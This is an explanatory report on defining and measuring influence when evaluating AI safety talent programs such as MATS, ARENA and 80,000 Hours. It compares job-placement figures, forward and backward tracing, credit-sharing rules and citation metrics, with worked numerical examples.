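# Defining and Measuring Influence When Evaluating AI Safety Talent Programs

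## What AI safety talent programs are and what their evaluations usually report

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since the mid-2010s, a number of organizations have emerged whose main work is running talent programs, which are fellowships, camps, courses and workshops meant to find or train people for the field. Most programs last from a few days to a few months. Funders hope that some participants will go on to shape the field, and evaluators try to find out whether any did and whether the program contributed much to that.

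### The main kinds of program

In a mentored research fellowship, an established researcher supervises a junior one. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, is the usual example. Its winter 2027 round lasts 12 weeks, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several smaller groups, and MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 selection round, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers.

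AI Safety Camp works with volunteer teams and far less money. In their appeal for the eleventh edition, the organizers put the minimum cost of hosting 25 projects at $40,000 plus some leftover funds. They describe the camp as "part incubator and part talent funnel". According to the call for the 2026 edition, a project lead proposes an idea, the organizers help turn it into a plan, and the lead picks a team, which then works online for three months.

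Selective workshops are shorter and produce little written work. Participants mostly gain conversations and acquaintances. Two well-known series in the late 2010s were run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills. AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) lasted a few days, and a summer fellows program, known as MSFP or AISFP, lasted a few weeks. Career histories collected by Asya, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), include a later workshop of this type, Icecone, held in 2022. Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since late 2022, met many of his future colleagues at Icecone.

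Bootcamps and courses teach a set curriculum. ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, covers the machine-learning engineering that technical safety research requires. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 round, and 26 people finished. BlueDot Impact runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours and says that over 10,000 people have taken them. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, TARA's report on a part-time technical training program, says that BlueDot planned to train 100,000 people over four and a half years.

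Policy fellowships serve the same purpose for government and think tanks. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship in London or Washington built around a supervised research project. The fellowship drew 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, although the director's note in the same document gives the number as 74. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise directly in US government offices and think tanks.

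Some of these programs try to find a few exceptional people, some try to train many, and some do both. AIRCS aimed to find a few people of unusual ability and get them to take the field seriously, so a workshop might have been a great success even if 29 of its 30 guests carried on as before. BlueDot's introductory courses are a clear example of training, since they teach the basics to thousands of people and no single graduate matters much to the result. MATS does some of each, because its staff look for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook" and also want to relieve a general shortage of researchers.

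A low admission rate is a poor guide to whether a program's organizers aim to train participants or to search for exceptional people. Only about one in twenty ARENA applicants finishes the bootcamp, yet its staff judge it largely by how much the average participant improved. That average is a sensible measure for a training program but nearly useless for a search program.

### From activity to impact

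Program evaluators commonly arrange results in a chain from activities to outputs, which are the things participants produce, and then to outcomes, which are changes in the participants' own positions. Nina Panickssery's career, as described on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, is an example. The activity was a summer of mentoring in 2023. The output was a paper on steering a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the ACL conference in 2024. The outcome was a job as a research scientist at Anthropic.

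Next is influence, which is a change in what other people in the field research, build, decide or legislate that an evaluator can trace to a person or their work. Here, that would mean other groups using the steering method, or colleagues at Anthropic training or testing models differently because of her. Impact is the good or harm that results from that influence. An evaluator can establish the output and the outcome from a MATS testimonial. The award hints at influence, since judges outside the program gave it, but for stronger evidence an evaluator would have to look at what other researchers did afterwards.

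Influence and impact need separate names because influence can be bad. MATS lists OpenAI among the leading organizations that have hired its alumni. The organizers of AI Safety Camp also list one alumni job at OpenAI, but they say they consider positions there "net negative" and are seriously concerned about positions at other leading labs. So two programs can record the same kind of job and disagree about whether it counts for or against them. MATS has faced a milder version of this problem. In its 2024 alumni survey, three alumni described themselves as working on AI capabilities, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic.

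Every link in the chain also needs a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person, or to the field, without the program. For example, ARENA's 2026 report states that six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the last day of the bootcamp, and that all six had those offers before it began. ARENA therefore did not get them the jobs, though it may have made them better at the work.

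Often a program helps participants do sooner what they would have done anyway. ARENA's participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, so the five-week course saved them a little under five weeks. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, estimates that without the camp he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later. If someone would have entered the field a year later without a program and then works in it for thirty years, the program added roughly one year of work, and a report that counts the whole career overstates the effect thirtyfold. Selection makes the problem worse, because the harder a program is to get into, the more likely its participants would have done well elsewhere.

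A few people may account for most of what a program achieves. Someone who opens a new line of research gives work to everyone who takes it up, and a founder creates jobs for others, so the largest contributions can be many times the typical one. If 35 people in a cohort of 36 each contribute one unit of value and the other contributes 100, that one person accounts for 74% of the total, yet removing them would hardly change the share of the cohort with jobs in the field. AI Safety Camp's own records show something like this pattern. Its organizers list eleven projects that later raised about $1.4 million in grants in total. One project, on policy proposals for high-risk AI, received about 43% of the money, and the top two received about 65%. The list omits the many camp projects that raised nothing. Grants reflect what funders liked, and some work simply costs more, so this is weak evidence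 about value, but it does show why the camp's supporters call its approach "hits based". When value is this concentrated, the evaluation of a whole program can depend on one counterfactual judgment about one person.

### What a typical report measures

MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension is a good example of these evaluations, partly because it openly describes the weak spots. The extension gave 36 scholars (MATS's older word for fellows) nearly four more months, from April 1 to July 25, to finish research they had begun in the ten-week main program. The headline results are that about 75% of the scholars published in some form (a paper, a forum post or a codebase) and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the end. Another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

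The career figures rest on 18 respondents, half the cohort, so 61% is eleven people. If none of the 18 who did not reply had full-time safety work, the true share was 31%; if all of them did, it was 81%. The authors themselves warn of the small sample and of response bias. The problem gets worse with time, as fewer alumni reply. The unsigned analysis mentioned above also covers an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, and it lists just four people under this extension. All four worked at AI safety organizations, a rate of 100%. (The analysis's table and its written summary do not agree on the overall rates, so it deserves little weight beyond this point.)

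Those 18 had also come through several stages of selection. The winter program before the extension had 63 scholars, as Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported for MATS. Fifty applied to stay on and 36 were accepted. To get in, they needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, usually from a grantmaker. People with all three already had good prospects in the field.

The results also contain smaller ambiguities. MATS says in one place that 57% of the scholars who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the cohort, and in another that 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. "Full-time on AI safety" must include some of the third of respondents who were doing independent research, which can mean a funded project or a gap between jobs. MATS also reports some bad outcomes. Most of the scholars hoped to join a frontier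 lab, a company that builds the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did. Three of the 18 respondents were unemployed after five months, which MATS calls a partial failure of its own processes for helping people leave the program.

Even if every number were exact, an evaluator would know that most of the scholars produced something and that most stayed in the field, but not whether their publications led any other researcher to change course, or how many of the eleven would have been in AI safety anyway. One respondent said a new job "probably only happened because of MATS", which is the right sort of evidence, but it is one person's guess. Five months is also too short for a rare large success to show, if there was one.

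Other programs report much the same things. ARENA's staff lead with satisfaction (8.8 out of 10 for enjoyment) and self-rated skill, which rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists what each project in its tenth edition produced. Nearly all programs report a figure for jobs. BlueDot Impact's headline figure is that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, while GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni are in longer-term AI governance roles a year after the fellowship. In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year worked somewhere in the AI safety field. Its 2026 website gives 75%, without that restriction on graduation date.

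| Program | Reported figure | What counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% of 18 respondents | Full-time work on AI safety | Within five months |
| MATS, 2025 call for applications | 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security | At least several months after the program |
| MATS, 2026 website | 75% of alumni | Working in AI alignment, transparency or security | Varies by cohort |
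| GovAI | About 60% of alumni | A longer-term role in AI governance | One year |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates | An "impactful role" | Within six months |
| ARENA, 2026 | 6 of 26 participants | A confirmed full-time job in AI safety | Last day of the program |

The second column is a poor basis for ranking the programs. GovAI's staff set a stricter test than MATS's staff did for the extension, because they count neither temporary posts nor moves into AI safety work outside governance. The drop from 80% to 75% at MATS may only reflect that newer alumni have had less time to find jobs. BlueDot's 25% would still be 875 of the 3,500 people it says it trained in 2024, which is more than the 631 who have ever taken part in MATS. BlueDot also says that only "a few thousand people" in the world are working to make AI go well, so either its graduates make up a surprisingly large share of the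 field or its staff define "impactful" broadly.

### What depends on the answer

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which aims to get more able people working to prevent global catastrophes, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Asya, a team member. The total includes funding for career advice and university groups as well as talent programs. MATS and BlueDot are both grantees, and BlueDot says it has raised $71 million so far. AI Safety Camp, meanwhile, was telling donors that it could not continue without their support.

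Asya's case for this spending starts with the argument that a person who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled their own contribution. She grants that this depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and on how easy it is to change other people's careers. She also lists ways the work can do harm, such as giving power to people who then make the field worse. Her evidence is mainly about how easy it is to change careers, and comes chiefly from career histories and two surveys in which her team asked people what had influenced theirs. Most of it concerns outcomes, and it suggests that programs change what people work on. Whether those people then changed the field is a separate question, and a funder who answers it with the wrong measure could spend tens of millions of dollars on the wrong programs.

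To answer that question, an evaluator needs a measure of influence itself. An evaluator can apply each of the five main candidates forward, from a cohort to its members' later careers, or backward, from influential people to the programs they attended.

- Citations count how often other researchers refer to a person's published work.
- Founding a research agenda means starting a named line of research, with its own problem statement and methods, that other people take up.
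- Leadership at an AI lab means directing safety work, or the decisions that depend on it, inside a company that builds advanced models.
- Policy change means a law, regulation or official practice that differs because of something the person wrote, advised or decided.
- Peer nomination means that well-informed people in the field name the person when an evaluator asks whose work has mattered.

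## Choosing a definition of influence before collecting data

An evaluator who collects all five measures before choosing one can usually find one that makes a given program look good. Research fellowships tend to do well on citations and policy fellowships poorly, regardless of how much either has contributed to the field. Writing the definition down before looking at any results is safer, and the definition needs to specify more than the name of a measure.

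### What the definition has to settle

The most important choice in defining influence is whose behavior counts. A GovAI fellow whose memo changes how a government office tests AI models has influenced that government but perhaps no researchers, and a citation count would miss the memo. That omission is fine if the evaluator only wants to know whether a program improved research, but it determines the result when the evaluator compares a research fellowship with a policy fellowship.

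Alumni keep working after an evaluation ends, so the definition also has to specify how long after the program their work counts. If an evaluator compares a 2019 cohort with a 2024 cohort on the same day, the older one has had five more years to produce something. The evaluator also has to choose between total influence and influence per participant, because the two measures can easily rank programs differently.

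The evaluator also needs a credit rule, which states how to divide credit for a person or result among several programs, mentors or co-authors. Many people in AI safety have taken a course, attended a workshop and done a fellowship, and the organizations that ran them can all list these people as alumni. Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to subtract harmful influence, list it separately or ignore it.

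A definition that settles all of this might read: "Influence is the number of people from the 2023 cohort who, by the end of 2028, had changed either the research direction of a group they did not belong to or a written safety policy at a lab or government body. Credit is split equally among the programs each person attended, and harmful changes are listed separately." Another evaluator might prefer different terms, but two people applying this definition to the same cohort should get similar counts, which is unlikely if they are given only the word "influential".

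### Position, reputation and decisions

Sociologists and political scientists had a similar argument in the 1950s and 1960s about how to tell who holds power. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills focused on position, arguing that the people at the top of the largest corporations, the military and the federal government ran the United States because of the posts they held. This approach takes little work and is easy to check, since it needs only a list of important posts and their holders. But a person's title does not show whether they got anyone to do anything.

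Floyd Hunter used reputation to identify Atlanta's leaders in *Community Power Structure* (1953). He collected more than 175 names of prominent residents from civic organizations and other local sources, then had 14 judges pick the top leaders, which gave him a list of 40. This method can reveal people who hold no office and work through others. Critics objected that asking who runs a city assumes that someone does, and that judges may just name whoever is famous.

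In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions in three areas of public life in New Haven (urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations). He worked out who had proposed the measures that passed and who had blocked the ones that failed. Mostly different people led in each area, which would not be visible in a single list of powerful residents. Dahl had earlier defined power as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. This is close to what a program evaluator means by influence, because it includes a counterfactual.

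Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also use power to keep issues off the agenda, which leaves no decision to study. They imagined a professor who means to complain about a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent. The minutes would show no conflict. Similarly, if an AI safety grantmaker's well-known dislike of a research direction stopped anyone from applying for money to pursue it, an evaluator looking through rejected applications would find no evidence of that influence.

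Three of the five measures fit this scheme fairly well. Leadership at an AI lab measures position, peer nomination measures reputation, and policy change measures decisions. The fit still depends on the evaluator's method. Counting job titles at Anthropic measures position, while tracing a delayed release to one person's objection measures a decision.

Citations do not fit any one definition of influence well. Each one records a small decision by another author, who may have built on the cited work or may only have mentioned a paper that everyone mentions. A citation count therefore mixes decisions with reputation in unknown proportions. Founding a research agenda is closest to the influence Bachrach and Baratz described, though it usually brings a question to people's attention instead of keeping one from them. It seldom happens at a meeting or vote that an evaluator could observe.

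The scheme also fails at a more basic level, because the power studies were mostly about who gets their way when people disagree, whereas a good research idea can spread without opposition. Nor was any of the three methods meant for judging programs. Mills could show that someone held an important post, but an evaluator also needs to know whether a fellowship helped them get it.

The old debate is still useful for choosing a pair of measures. Pairing a count of lab titles with a count of senior government posts would still miss people who have influence without holding office. Lab titles and peer nominations are prone to different errors, so someone who appears on only one of those two lists is worth a closer look.

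### Forward tracking and backward tracing

Forward tracking follows a whole cohort to find its influential members, while backward tracing starts with influential people and identifies the programs they attended or credit. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose, for example, that the field has 100 influential people and that no one attended both of the following programs.

| | Program A | Program B |
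|---|---|---|
| Alumni | 40 | 1,000 |
| Influential alumni | 6 | 20 |
| Cost | $2 million | $3 million |
| Share of alumni who are influential | 15% | 2% |
| Share of the field's influential people | 6% | 20% |
| Cost per influential person | About $333,000 | $150,000 |

Forward tracking favors A, whose alumni are more than seven times as likely to be influential. Backward tracing favors B, which has more than three times as many influential alumni. B also costs less than half as much per influential person. Because all of these figures are correct, an evaluator who had not chosen a definition in advance could honestly report that either program is better.

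These figures are useful for different purposes. The 15% matters to an applicant who wants to know what their peers would be like, or to a funder who thinks mentors' time is the scarce resource. The 20% is mostly useful to a historian of the field studying where its leading people came from. A funder with a fixed budget should care most about cost, but the average cost is only a rough guide, since doubling B's budget might only bring in weaker applicants.

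Backward tracing can also mislead because a large program will appear in many careers simply because of its size. Suppose 5,000 people work in the field, including every graduate of both programs. B's alumni are then 20% of the field and 20% of its influential people, which is what an evaluator would expect if B had chosen people at random and taught them nothing. A's alumni are 0.8% of the field and 6% of its influential people. That is a much better sign, but A may only be good at choosing people who were already likely to become influential.

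The two methods also have different weaknesses. Forward tracking needs a full list of participants and a way to find them years later, and those who left the field are the least likely to answer. Backward tracing avoids the long search but misses participants who did not become influential, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a program fails. It also depends on who chose the influential people and on what those people remember. An evaluator with the budget for only one method should probably track forward for a program of 40 and trace backward for a program of 1,000, where following everyone would be expensive and a few people may account for most of the value.

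Neither method shows how many alumni would have become influential without the program. If all six of A's influential alumni owe their influence to A, B is still cheaper per person as long as at least 10 of its 20 owe theirs to B. If only eight do, B's cost rises to $375,000 per person and A is cheaper. Eight out of 20 would be a generous guess for a short online course.

### Credit rules

Counterfactual credit gives each program credit for whatever would not have happened without it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that has steered many people toward AI safety, used this rule for years and described its faults in the notes to its 2018 review. In one example, Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of value after Group A spends 49 hours helping her and Group B spends one. If she needed both groups, each gets credit for all 50 units, so the total credit is twice the value of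 the change. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither gets any credit, because the change would have happened without it.

Splitting by hours would give Group A 49 units and Group B one, which rewards a group for working slowly. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have arrived. It gives each group 25 units in both versions of Sally's story. The credit now adds up to the total value, but an evaluator needs to know what would have happened under every combination of helpers, and five programs make 32 combinations. Staff at 80,000 Hours wrote that they had considered other ways of sharing credit and found major complications or drawbacks in each.

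Credit for a result is usually shared. 80,000 Hours (2019) acknowledged in its main review for 2018 that its best results had also depended on many other people. Often its adviser suggested a career path and then introduced the person to experts already working in it.

The rule for crediting shared alumni can substantially change a program's apparent cost per influential person. If four of Program A's six influential alumni had taken Program B's course first, and both programs counted them, the programs would report a total of 26 influential people when there are only 22. Crediting only the latest program would give A six and B 16, an equal split would give A four and B 18, and crediting only the earliest would give A two and B 20. A's cost per influential person would be about $333,000, $500,000 or $1 million, respectively. Most published evaluations do not state which rule they use.

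No single rule suits every purpose. The counterfactual rule suits a funder who is deciding whether to close one program, with everything else unchanged, and who needs to know what would be lost. It is misleading when a funder adds up the claims of ten programs to see what the whole portfolio achieved, because it can count the same person more than once. An equal split is crude, but it avoids this double counting.

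### Influence and benefit

The case for distinguishing influence from benefit is stronger in AI safety than in most fields because failure is harder to see. A company that makes something useless loses its customers, but a safety project can address a problem that has little to do with the main risks, or use a clever method that doesn't work, and the people involved may never find out. Some advisers to projects in the field call this "hidden failure". They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption, which consists of users, citations and funding, is fairly easy to observe. Effectiveness is harder to observe and may be negative, in which case harm increases in proportion to adoption.

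Suppose a team publishes a test for dangerous behavior in AI models and every major lab adopts it. If the test misses the behavior and the labs relax other precautions because their models pass, the team has made things worse. It would still look like one of the most successful teams in the field when measured by citations, lab adoption and, very likely, peer nomination.

Some insiders share this worry. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and has worked on AI strategy for years, has said the odds that such large-scale work turns out to be good rather than bad are worse than 51 to 49. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. But if he is roughly right, a funder can learn very little about how much good a program did from a list of its influential alumni.

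People who disagree about whether a program does good can still agree that it has influence. 80,000 Hours is a good example. One critic, a former large donor, thinks it has had tremendous influence on the effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) but doubts that this was good. Some critics think it draws people away from valuable work on other problems. Others share its concern about AI but blame it for sending people to companies that are making AI more powerful. Its supporters would dispute both complaints, but hardly anyone on either side denies that it changed a lot of careers.

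That seems right, and it is a good reason to measure influence before judging it, but the evaluator still has to judge it. If six of Program B's 20 influential alumni did harm, and each person's influence was the same size, subtracting those six from the other 14 leaves a net of eight. B's cost per net influential person is then $375,000, which is worse than A's if none of A's alumni did harm. Two funders who disagree about those six people will disagree about which program to fund. The evaluator can list the disputed cases by name or type so that each funder can apply their own view.

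### How 80,000 Hours measured career changes

80,000 Hours is an unusually good case because it has revised its measures in public for more than a decade, and its staff wrote down what went wrong. They had to settle most of the same questions that evaluators of talent programs face. However, 80,000 Hours is not a talent program in the narrow sense, and the career changes it measured are outcomes, not influence.

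80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counted 107 "significant plan changes" up to December 2013. A change counted if the person said their confidence in some career, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20 percentage points, they credited 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible explanation of how it happened. Moving from a 55% to a 75% chance of going to medical school was just enough. The staff estimated the total cost at about £3,500 per change, including what they could have donated if they had taken jobs in order to give money away. They admitted that they had probably overstated their role, partly because about a quarter of the 107 people knew them personally.

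80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* (2015) dropped the 20-point threshold, which was hard to measure and did not match what anyone meant by changing plans. Under the new definition, a person only had to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Staff would count these reports every month. Once every year or two, they would separately estimate what the average change was worth and how much of it would have happened anyway. This division was sensible because the monthly count was fairly unambiguous and the hard judgments were confined to the separate estimate. The count's weakness was that it gave equal weight to a student who switches degrees and someone who goes on to run a research group.

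So the staff began weighting changes by their expected counterfactual value, and called the resulting units impact-adjusted significant plan changes, or IASPC points. At the end of 2017, they added categories worth 100 and 1,000 points to the scale. According to *80,000 Hours annual review released*, total points on the new scale had doubled in a year, from roughly 1,200 to 2,400. One person in the 1,000-point category accounted for about 40% of the 2017 total.

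By the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours had settled on a scale of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points. A typical 100-point change was someone moving into a promising position in one of its priority careers, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI, largely because of 80,000 Hours. Ten points often meant about a 10% chance of reaching such a position. One point was originally supposed to equal one extra person pledging to give a share of their income to charity. For the highest ratings, 80,000 Hours also asked donors and relevant organizations to estimate the person's value, an early form of the expert weights that later surveys used.

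The ratings could be negative, and 2018 was the first year in which staff formally recorded negative changes. They had five, and suspected that there were more. They gave no details, because readers might have recognized the people. That year's results show how much the scale mattered:

| | 2017 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-point changes | 632 | 487 | −23% |
| 10-point changes | 50 | 38 | −24% |
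| 100-point changes | 2 | 10 | +400% |
| 1,000-point changes | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Total points, original weights | 2,211 | 1,713 | −23% |
| Total points, revised weights | 3,072 | 2,068 | −33% |

The revised weights were 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000, which the staff thought were closer to the real values. On those weights 2018 looks worse, because 2017 had the only 1,000-point change. The staff calculated that without the person who made that change, total points on the original weights would have grown by 28%, though their own table implies somewhat more. The staff cared most about 100-point changes, which had increased fivefold, but these usually took years, so the credit belonged mainly to earlier work.

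Some of the decline came from changes in how staff collected and scored the data. They had removed survey appeals from the website, and responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909, which they thought was the main reason for the drop in 1-point changes. They had also become stricter about what deserved ten points, which lowered that count by perhaps 20%. An outsider who read only the totals would have concluded that the organization was getting worse at its job.

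The more serious problem was judging what people would have done without 80,000 Hours. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review about this in more detail. Several gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than the review had. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, she estimated that the review had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. Five changes that had earned 100 points or more failed a later, stricter standard. The staff had been too ready to believe people who said 80,000 Hours had changed their lives, especially people with other ties to effective altruism who might well have switched anyway. They also concluded that many donors had not found the points useful.

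In 2019, 80,000 Hours decided to replace the points with two measures to be used side by side. The first used detailed case studies of the few "top plan changes" that probably accounted for most of the value. From these, staff estimated discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs), which are roughly the years of work at the height of a career that 80,000 Hours had added, adjusted for how valuable the work was. The second was a count of "criteria-based" changes, which covered more people and was quicker to rate. *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 11 net new top plan changes and 188 criteria-based changes for 2020.

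The criteria-based rule was much easier to apply. In the 2022 user survey, it covered people who had taken a different job or graduate course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,021 respondents who said that the organization had increased their impact, 266 met these criteria. Staff considered 19 of those the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and 69 moderately impressive. The headline figure from the same survey could therefore be 1,021, 266 or 19, and the largest required the least checking.

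Neither measure became a single number by which to run the organization, as revenue can be for a company. The evaluators thought that DIPYs came closest, but the estimates took hundreds of hours and lagged by years. Different staff members gave the same case different ratings, and so did the same person at different times. People may also have overstated how much 80,000 Hours had helped them out of politeness, because its own employees were asking. By 2022, the organization was weighing the case studies alongside its own user survey, two outside surveys, website data and impressions of the quality of its work. This was probably the right decision after the trouble with points, although it is less satisfying than having a single score.

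The main outside objection to DIPYs is that the total depends mostly on the impact adjustment. Suppose that 80,000 Hours adds ten years to one person's AI safety career at an AI company and ten years to another person's career in global health. If the staff think a year of the AI safety work is worth 20 times as much, the total is 210 adjusted years, 200 of them from the AI safety career. A funder who thinks that AI poses no serious danger would count that career as roughly zero and get a total of about ten. A funder who thinks that the job at the AI company does harm might get a negative total. The staff and both funders could reach these different totals while agreeing about what the two people did and how much 80,000 Hours had helped.

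People who have built similar systems reply that an organization has to make these judgments anyway when it decides whom to help, so it may as well record them. That is a good reason to use the adjustment internally, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust the total. Publishing the unadjusted years beside the adjusted ones would solve much of this problem, both here and for the quality-adjusted research years that some evaluators of talent programs use. It would also help when an organization's priorities change. 80,000 Hours (2025) now directs its proactive effort toward the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), so its staff might weight the same two careers differently today.

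Outsiders would still be unable to check the underlying cases. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, a staff member explained that much of the evidence contained personal details or came from other people's analyses that the organization could not share. A donor who disagreed with an adjustment therefore could not redo the calculation.

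## Counting publications and citations

Anyone can check citation counts against public records, whereas donors could not redo 80,000 Hours' calculations because much of the evidence was private. One person can collect the counts for a whole cohort in a few days. One assessor's likes and dislikes are also unlikely to affect the result much, since hundreds of other authors decided what to cite. But the assessor still chooses whose papers to count and how to add them up, and those choices can easily double a program's total.

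### Building the count

The evaluator starts with a list of everyone who took part, including people who later left the field. Anyone who has published nothing stays on the list with a count of zero. Working from a program's page of notable alumni would leave out nearly all the zeros and make the average look much better than it is.

The evaluator then matches each person to an author record in a database such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar. Names often make this difficult. MATS's *Winter 2023*, a page about the 2022–23 cohort and its research, lists Nina Panickssery with her former surname, Rimsky, and Jeremy Rubinoff with the name Rubi Hudson, which is the one on the paper. A search for the names on old application forms could easily miss their work. A search for a common name can also pick up a stranger's papers. Checking co-authors and employers catches most of these errors, and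 asking alumni to confirm their own lists catches more.

Some people attend more than one round, so the evaluator needs a rule for which round to count them in. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of selection data, assigns them to their latest round. Fellows who went on to an extension are therefore left out of the main program's figures. Of the 27 people left under the seventh main program, 19 had published, and the mean was 10.3 citations. Of the 46 under its extension, 37 had published, and the mean was 18.9. The extension may well have helped, but MATS also chose who could stay for it. An evaluator who wants to know what the main program led to should include the extension fellows in its figures.

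Next, the evaluator decides which papers count. Papers written during the program are the easiest to connect to it, but the idea often came from the mentor. Later papers reveal more about the person's career and less about what the program added. Papers from before the program should not count, although they are useful evidence about selection. A publication count also partly measures whom a program admitted. In the same analysis, a model using application data ranked a fellow who published above one who did not about 72% to 78% of the time. In the two most recent rounds, the strongest predictor was a score for the applicant's existing publication record. The samples were small and the analysts tested the model on the same people they had fitted it to, so it would probably do worse on new applicants.

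An evaluator who counts only safety papers also has to define safety. MATS's research page includes HireWatch, a test of whether language models follow US employment law when they help with hiring. People would disagree about whether this is AI safety. Two assessors should sort the borderline papers before either sees the citation counts, because they may be more inclined to classify a paper as safety research if they know it is highly cited.

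Removing duplicates means merging the preprint of a paper with its conference version. It also means counting a paper once when several alumni wrote it. MATS's 2022–23 page lists eight papers with 2,554 citations in total. One of them, Panickssery's paper on steering the Llama 2 model, has 671 citations and four fellows among its authors. If an evaluator added up each fellow's citations instead, that paper would count four times, and the cohort's total would be 5,724. (MATS's homepage puts Panickssery in the summer 2023 cohort, so it is not even clear that all of the 671 belong here.)

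To normalize a paper's citations, the evaluator divides them by the average for papers from the same field and year. A 2023 paper with 60 citations scores 2.0 if the average is 30, while a 2025 paper with 12 citations scores 3.0 if the average is 4, so the newer paper is doing better for its age. Choosing the field is harder because AI safety has no agreed boundary. If the average is 20 for machine learning as a whole and 50 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, an interpretability paper with 40 citations scores either 2.0 or 0.8. Publication dates also need checking. MATS's research page dates a paper on activation engineering to August 2023, but the cohort page shows August 2026. An evaluator who used the later date would compare three years of citations with the average for papers a few weeks old.

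Raw paper counts have become harder to compare across years because many researchers now write with the help of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in preprints. On arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, authors who seemed to have adopted language models posted about a third more papers than similar authors who had not. The method can misclassify people, and adopters may have been about to write more anyway. Still, if a 2026 cohort writes a third more papers than a 2022 cohort, better tools may account for the whole difference.

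### Means, medians and the h-index

Suppose that the ten members of a cohort have 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 18 and 460 citations. The mean is 50 and the median is 3. The program's staff could truthfully report the mean as the average, although nine of the ten members have fewer than 20 citations. Without the most-cited person, the mean would be 4.4. A second cohort whose members each had 20 citations would have a lower mean than the first (20 compared with 50) but a much higher median (20 compared with 3).

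The median citation count suits a training program, and the mean suits a search program. An evaluator can report both in one line, along with the top paper's citation count.

A single paper can account for much of a cohort's citations. In March 2026, MATS's list for summer 2024 had 35 papers with 1,215 citations in total, a mean of 34.7 and a median of 15. One paper, on how language models refuse requests, had 389 citations, almost a third of the total.

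The h-index gives more weight to steady output than to a single highly cited paper. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005 to measure individual scientists. It is the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 25, 9, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations but fewer than five have at least five. If the top paper went from 25 citations to 2,500, the index would still be 4.

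A program's h-index depends mostly on the number and age of its papers. Suppose every cohort produces ten papers, with 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 5, 5, 2, 1 and 0 citations. One cohort has an h-index of 5, while four identical cohorts together have an h-index of 16. If each paper's citations then double, the index rises to 20. Because the index almost never falls, a program could report its highest h-index yet after years of getting worse.

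In the MATS lists, the eight papers from 2022–23 have an h-index of 8, the highest that eight papers can have, while the 35 papers from summer 2024 have an h-index of 17, even though the earlier papers have more than twice as many citations. The h-index is somewhat useful for comparing two researchers of similar age in the same field, but it is probably the worst of the common citation measures for comparing programs.

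### Credit for mentors and co-authors

Fractional counting divides a paper's citations equally among its authors and credits a program only with its own participants' shares. If a paper has 60 citations and four authors, one of whom was a fellow, the fellowship gets 15.

The choice between full and fractional counting makes a large difference to MATS's 2022–23 list. The most-cited paper there, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, has 757 citations and 19 authors. MATS names one of them, Meg Tong, as a fellow. The last author, Ethan Perez, works at Anthropic and mentors for MATS. Under full counting, the paper accounts for 30% of the cohort's citations. Under fractional counting, it counts as about 40 citations and drops to fourth place. The list's total falls from 2,554 to about 811. A paper on MATS's Winter 2024 list, about whether language models favor their own writing,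 has fewer citations (449) but only three authors, one of whom was a fellow. Its fractional value is therefore about 150, nearly four times that of the sycophancy paper.

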